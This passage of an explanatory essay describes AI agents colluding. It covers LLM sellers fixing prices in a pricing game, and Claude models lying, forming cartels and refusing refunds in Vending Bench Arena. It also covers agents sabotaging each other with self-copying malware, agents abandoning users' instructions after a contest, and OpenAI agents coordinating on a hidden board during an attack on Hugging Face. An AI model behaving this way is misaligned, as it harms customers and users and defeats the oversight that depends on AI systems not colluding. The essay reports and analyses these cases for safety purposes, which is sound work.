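Anthropic tested language models in a pricing game with three to eight sellers, all with the same wholesale price and the goal of maximising their own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by round 3. Without one, they used a public list to match each other's prices exactly. Matching prices is much weaker evidence of collusion than an explicit agreement, because competing sellers with the same wholesale price could also end up charging the same amount.

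Forgiveness can help a cartel survive too. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), two agents chose quantities, and each earned less when the other's quantity rose. Based on the game's profit formula, each would choose 5 if they competed and 3.75 if they maximised joint profit. When the experimenters made one agent's opponent choose 5.625, the agent responded with 5. When the opponent then cut its quantity to 2.5, the agent went back to 3.75. The same retaliation and forgiveness sustains cooperation in the donation game, but if the quantities here are goods for sale, customers would pay higher prices as a result.

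Training agents to protect themselves may make them treat customers worse. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how Claude models lied, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds in Vending Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing businesses. Anthropic attributed this to training for business tasks and training to resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when the company left both out of Claude Opus 4.8's training, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

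Agents can also make peace at their users' expense. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling any of them about the others. The agents sabotaged each other, sometimes with malicious software that copied itself. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while in most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or didn't end. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to decide which language to use, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. A truce was better than sabotage, but the agents could instead have asked their users to settle the conflict, as some did.

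The risk is greater when one AI system is supposed to check another. Hammond and colleagues warn that many methods for keeping AI safe depend on the systems not cooperating with each other. In the attack on the AI model host Hugging Face, OpenAI agents coordinated through a hidden message board, and one cited its peers' participation as a reason to continue. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes training agents to work under other agents made them more likely to defer to each other. Tit-for-tat would not have prevented this, because it responds only to whether a partner cooperates, and these agents were cooperating with each other.
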